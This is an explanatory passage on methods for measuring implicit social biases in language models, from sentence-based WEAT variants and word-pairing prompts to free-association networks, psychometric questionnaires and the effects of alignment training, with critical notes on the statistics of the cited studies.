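Unlike GloVe, a large language model gives "cricket" a different vector in each sentence. It also computes a new vector at each layer, or stage of calculation, and Meta's small Llama 3 8B model has 32 layers. Many rare words enter the model in several pieces, each with its own vector. WEAT's formula still works on such vectors, but researchers must first choose a sentence, a layer and a way to combine the pieces, and each choice can change the score. Many companies also keep their models' internal vectors private, so recent tests mostly examine what the models write.

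### Sentence templates and sampled contexts

May and colleagues called their sentence version of WEAT the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They inserted each word into several plain sentences, such as "This is Katie." and "Adam is there.", and applied the WEAT formula to the sentence vectors. The sentences have little content of their own, so any association should come from the inserted word. The table compares the effect sizes for GloVe, where a sentence's vector is the average of its word vectors, with those for three language models from 2018. An asterisk marks results significant at the 0.01 level after correction for multiple tests.

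| Test | Input | GloVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects | Word | 1.50* | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Flowers/insects | Sentences | 1.56* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| European American/African American names | Word | 1.41* | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| European American/African American names | Sentences | 0.52* | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male/female names, career/family | Word | 1.81 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
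| Male/female names, career/family | Sentences | 1.74* | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The newer models appear to have lost most of the associations, but the test probably missed some. BERT scored close to zero for flowers when the test used single words, yet Bao found that BERT models link flowers with liking when they fill in a missing word. May and colleagues warn that SEAT can detect an association but cannot show that a model lacks one.

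The results were also inconsistent. The mathematics and science tests share most of their words, so they should give similar results. But for BERT the p-values were 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science, and for GPT they were 0.89 and 0.0001. Sentences gave significant results more often than single words, although the effects were usually smaller. One likely reason is that the permutation test counts "This is Katie." and "Katie is here." as separate observations, even though both depend on the same name.

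The choice of vector may be part of the problem. For BERT, SEAT uses the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence rather than the vector of the word being tested. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) argues that sentence vectors can hide associations, and instead tests the word's own vector within its sentence. Cosines are also hard to interpret in these models because of anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions.

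Guo and Caliskan replaced the templates with natural sentences in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (2020). Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) draws a random sentence for each test word, calculates the WEAT effect size from the words' vectors in those sentences, and repeats this many times. It then combines the results with a random-effects model, which researchers normally use to pool separate studies:

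combined effect = sum of vᵢdᵢ / sum of vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1/(Vᵢ + τ²)

Here dᵢ is the effect size in sample i, Vᵢ is its sampling variance, and τ² is the variance between samples. With equal weights, if half the samples had an effect size of 1.2 and half had −0.2, the combined effect would be 0.5, but the spread would show that the association depends heavily on context. The combined effects were largest in ELMo, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2.

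CEAT reduces the dependence on a few artificial sentences, but its p-values should be read with the same caution as WEAT's. Researchers can draw as many sentences as they like, and in a random-effects model the standard error shrinks as the number of samples grows. But drawing more sentences that contain "Katie" cannot show whether other names would give the same result.

### Asking a model to pair words

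Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, developed a test that needs no vectors. The prompt gives a model two words, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices. The model must write one of the two names after each word on the list. If N(s, X) is the number of words from set X that the model pairs with s, the score is

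bias = N(Julia, wedding) / [N(Julia, wedding) + N(Julia, office)] + N(Ben, office) / [N(Ben, wedding) + N(Ben, office)] − 1

The score is 1 if Julia gets all the wedding words and Ben all the office words, −1 for the reverse, and zero if the words for each name are evenly mixed. Suppose there are seven words of each kind, and Julia gets three wedding words and one office word, while Ben gets the other four wedding words and six office words. The score is 3/4 + 6/10 − 1, or 0.35. The paper gives 0.29 for the same example because it divides by the seven words of each kind instead of the number of words each name received. The two methods agree when each name gets half the words.

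The researchers tested eight models in spring 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, and Alpaca-7B, which is based on an earlier Llama model. The tests covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and mostly used words from existing IATs.

GPT-4 showed almost no bias when the questions were direct. On questions that lacked the necessary information, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when it had to pair school subjects with "boy" or "girl", it gave five of seven sciences to "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects to "girl", a score of 0.43. Bai and colleagues describe this as "250% more likely", but five is 2.5 times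 two, which is 150% more.

The table gives average scores from the first version of the prompt in the main experiment.

| Test | All eight models | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black"/"white", unpleasant/pleasant | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Black"/"white", weapons/harmless objects | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Surnames of Black/white people, unpleasant/pleasant | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| Women/men, family/career | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
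| Women/men, humanities/science | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Old/young people, unpleasant/pleasant | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

A score of 1 can reflect a weak association, because the model must choose one of two words each time and even a slight preference produces the maximum score if it is consistent. The model also sees the entire list at once and could sort it into two groups before assigning a name to each group. Bai and colleagues advise against comparing these scores directly with IAT results.

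Larger models tended to have higher scores. Among the Llama 2 models, the average rose from 0.03 for the smallest to 0.25 for the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may have erased some associations from smaller models while larger ones kept them. A simpler explanation is that smaller models follow instructions less reliably and so give more random answers, which average to a score of zero.

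### The missing race result with names

The original WEAT for race used names, but the new test showed almost no association when it used surnames. This may be partly because the surnames were poor stimuli. The paper's examples are "Johnson" for Black people and "Miller" for white people, but many Black and white Americans have each of these names.

The results of the name tests were also unstable. GPT-4 scored 0.89 for Hispanic names in a pilot study in the winter of 2023–24 and zero in the main experiment. For Arab and Muslim names, it scored 0.56 in the pilot and −1, 0.21 and 0.12 with three versions of the prompt in the main experiment. Bai and colleagues report consistent bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes in their main text, but for 15, 17 and 15 with the three versions in their supplement. The gender and age results are more dependable because their averages were well above zero with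 every version.

### From associations to decisions

The researchers then tested whether a model's associations predict its choices. In one task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and decided who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. Across all models and topics, the choices followed stereotypes more often than chance, though less strongly than the word pairings did.

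When GPT-4 did the association and decision tasks in one prompt, each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. In the published regression, the probability rises from about 61% at a score of 0 to 81% at a score of 1. However, GPT-4 had just paired the same names with the same kinds of words, so it may have stayed consistent with its previous answer. For this reason, Bai and colleagues call the correlation mainly a sanity check.

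GPT-4 showed less bias when it judged one person at a time. When asked whether female students should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time, and when asked the same about the humanities, it always answered yes. A forced choice between two people can therefore reveal a preference that mostly doesn't appear when each person is judged separately.

### Do the vectors and the answers agree?

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's internal vectors, so Bai and colleagues calculated WEAT scores from the company's separate embedding models. These scores correlated with GPT-4's word pairings at 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 across stereotypes. With 21 stereotypes, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation is about 0.42 to 0.88. The embedding models' vectors and GPT-4's word pairings evidently share some associations.

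They also examined Llama 3 8B, whose vectors and answers come from the same model. The correlation across stereotypes reached 0.73 at layer 13 but fell to 0.30 at the last layer, where it was not significant. Choosing the best of 32 layers after seeing the results exaggerates the match. Across individual prompts, the unmodified vectors showed no significant relationship with the answers.

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) examines 470 first names in four small open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers averaged each name's vectors over many Wikipedia sentences and measured where the average fell on a gender axis. They also asked each model directly whether a person with that name was male or female. The table shows how closely both results matched the rescaled percentage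 of Americans with each name who are female.

| Model | Position on the gender axis (r) | Direct answer (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.40 | 0.91 |

Mistral's answers matched the statistics better than Llama's did, but its vectors matched them less well. One axis can therefore miss much of the information a model uses, so a weak score from the model's vectors does not mean the association is weak.

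A name's position also shifted with its context. After a sentence describing Jody as a nurse, the vector for "Jody" moved towards the female end, and the model became more likely to answer "female". Names used almost entirely for one sex changed less, except in OLMo. A static embedding can reflect that nurses are usually women, but its vector for "Jody" can't change when a sentence describes a particular Jody as a nurse.

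An and colleagues then had the models identify people's occupations from biographies, changing only the first name. Llama recognized dietitians more often when the biography used a female name (a correlation of 0.68 between a name's femininity and the model's accuracy) and pastors more often when it used a male name (−0.55). For each of 28 occupations, the researchers also measured how strongly a name's position on the gender axis was related to the probability of the correct answer. Across occupations, the correlation between this measure and the model's gender bias was 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral.

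The match was poor for some occupations. For nurses, Llama's accuracy depended strongly on the name's gender (0.66), but the relationship with the name's vector was weak (0.12). For accountants, the vectors suggested a clear male preference (−0.42), but accuracy hardly depended on the name (−0.10). The vectors roughly indicate the overall pattern but are unreliable for individual occupations.

### Free associations from models and people

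Most of these tests compare a model with a neutral score of zero instead of with people. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) compares models with people more directly, using free associations that both produced under the same procedure. People, Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku, a small Anthropic model, all gave three responses to each of about 12,000 cue words, with 100 repetitions per cue.

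The researchers linked each cue to its responses in a network and measured associations by simulating how activation spreads through it. At each step, a word keeps half its activation and divides the rest among its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. If "woman" starts with 100 units and its link to "mother" makes up a fifth of its total link strength, "mother" receives 10 units in the first step. After many steps, the activation that reaches a word such as "gentle" shows how closely that word is associated with "woman", including through intermediate words.

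People and all three models associated traits such as "compassionate" more with female words and traits such as "forceful" more with male words. The effect was strongest in people and weakest in Mistral. In all the networks, "african" also had relatively negative associations compared with other ethnic labels.

Other associations differed between people and the models. People's associations with "muslim" were relatively negative, but Mistral and Llama 3 had even more positive associations with "muslim" than with "christian". All three models showed a difference in valence between sexual orientations, whereas people showed almost none. Llama 3 also reversed the human pattern for American political parties, associating more anger, fear and disgust with Democrats than with Republicans.

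The political result is the least certain because it depends on how the researchers rescaled the activation. Under one common method, people appeared to feel both more joy and more sadness about Republicans. Abramski and colleagues chose another method partly because its results fitted a theory of opposite emotions. More generally, 100 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 100 people. Haiku's network had about 65,000 links, compared with 317,000 in the human one, which suggests that the model kept repeating the same responses.

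### Questionnaires designed for people

Researchers also give models questionnaires about explicit attitudes. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested established questionnaires about sexism, racism and moral values on 17 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 and several sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

Most models answered rephrased questions about as consistently as 150 American participants did, but reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism questions after the reversal. When a model often picks the first or last option, its answers don't measure an opinion about women.

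The scores for related attitudes were correlated in the same direction as in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. Jung and colleagues say this confirms the expected relationships. But with 17 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and the other two correlations they tested were weaker than 0.47.

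The researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving house. Models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to show more bias in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled its letters for women with words about warmth. In people, higher self-reported bias weakly predicts more biased behaviour. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive topics trigger learned safeguards in the models, while ordinary writing tasks do not.

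### Does later training remove an association?

Developers usually train a model in two stages. The first produces a base model trained to predict a huge amount of text. The second, often called alignment training, teaches it to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. Indirect tests should still find an association if the second stage only changed the model's explicit answers, but not if it removed the association.

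*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) supports the second possibility. It measured bias in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, at successive steps of alignment training. Explicit bias fell steadily, nearly to zero in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed within a stable range.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that alignment training reduced Llama 3 70B's explicit bias rate from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised the share of negative words that the model paired with "black" instead of "white" from 64.1% to 91.4%. When the prompts used racially distinctive names, the corresponding share for the aligned model was 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance. The paper's explanation is that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so its safeguards about race do not apply.

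Bai and colleagues found extreme scores for "black" and "white" but not for surnames. This may be because English uses "black" in many negative expressions, such as "black mood", that have nothing to do with race. A model that learned from these expressions would score in the same direction as people do on the race IAT without necessarily having the same association. The stereotypes about gender and careers are better evidence that associations remain after alignment training, because "Julia" and "Ben" have no such second meaning.

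Training can also change the associations themselves. In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024) trained BERT further on two versions of Wikipedia sentences, swapping words such as "aunt" and "uncle" so that one version always matched gender stereotypes and the other always contradicted them. The WEAT effect size for gender, science and the arts was 0.93 after training on the stereotypical version and −0.75 after training on the other. Changing fewer than 0.5% of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, was enough to shift the association.

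The training reversed the associations it targeted but left most other gender stereotypes in place. On a broader test in which 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences, the two models scored 61.0 and 58.9. Alignment training could have the same effect, reducing the stereotypes that its examples cover and leaving related ones almost unchanged. Such training may also explain the unusually positive associations with "muslim" in Mistral and Llama 3, but Abramski and colleagues did not test the corresponding base models.

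A model's answers can also change without any training. When Bai and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to treat all groups equally, its average association score fell from 0.40 to 0.24. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering also reduces implicit bias in some cases. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the learned association must still be there even if it no longer appears in the answer.

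Since Bai and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude 3, it has become common for models to reason before answering. The scores from those tests may therefore be a poor guide to how models in late 2026 answer the same prompts.
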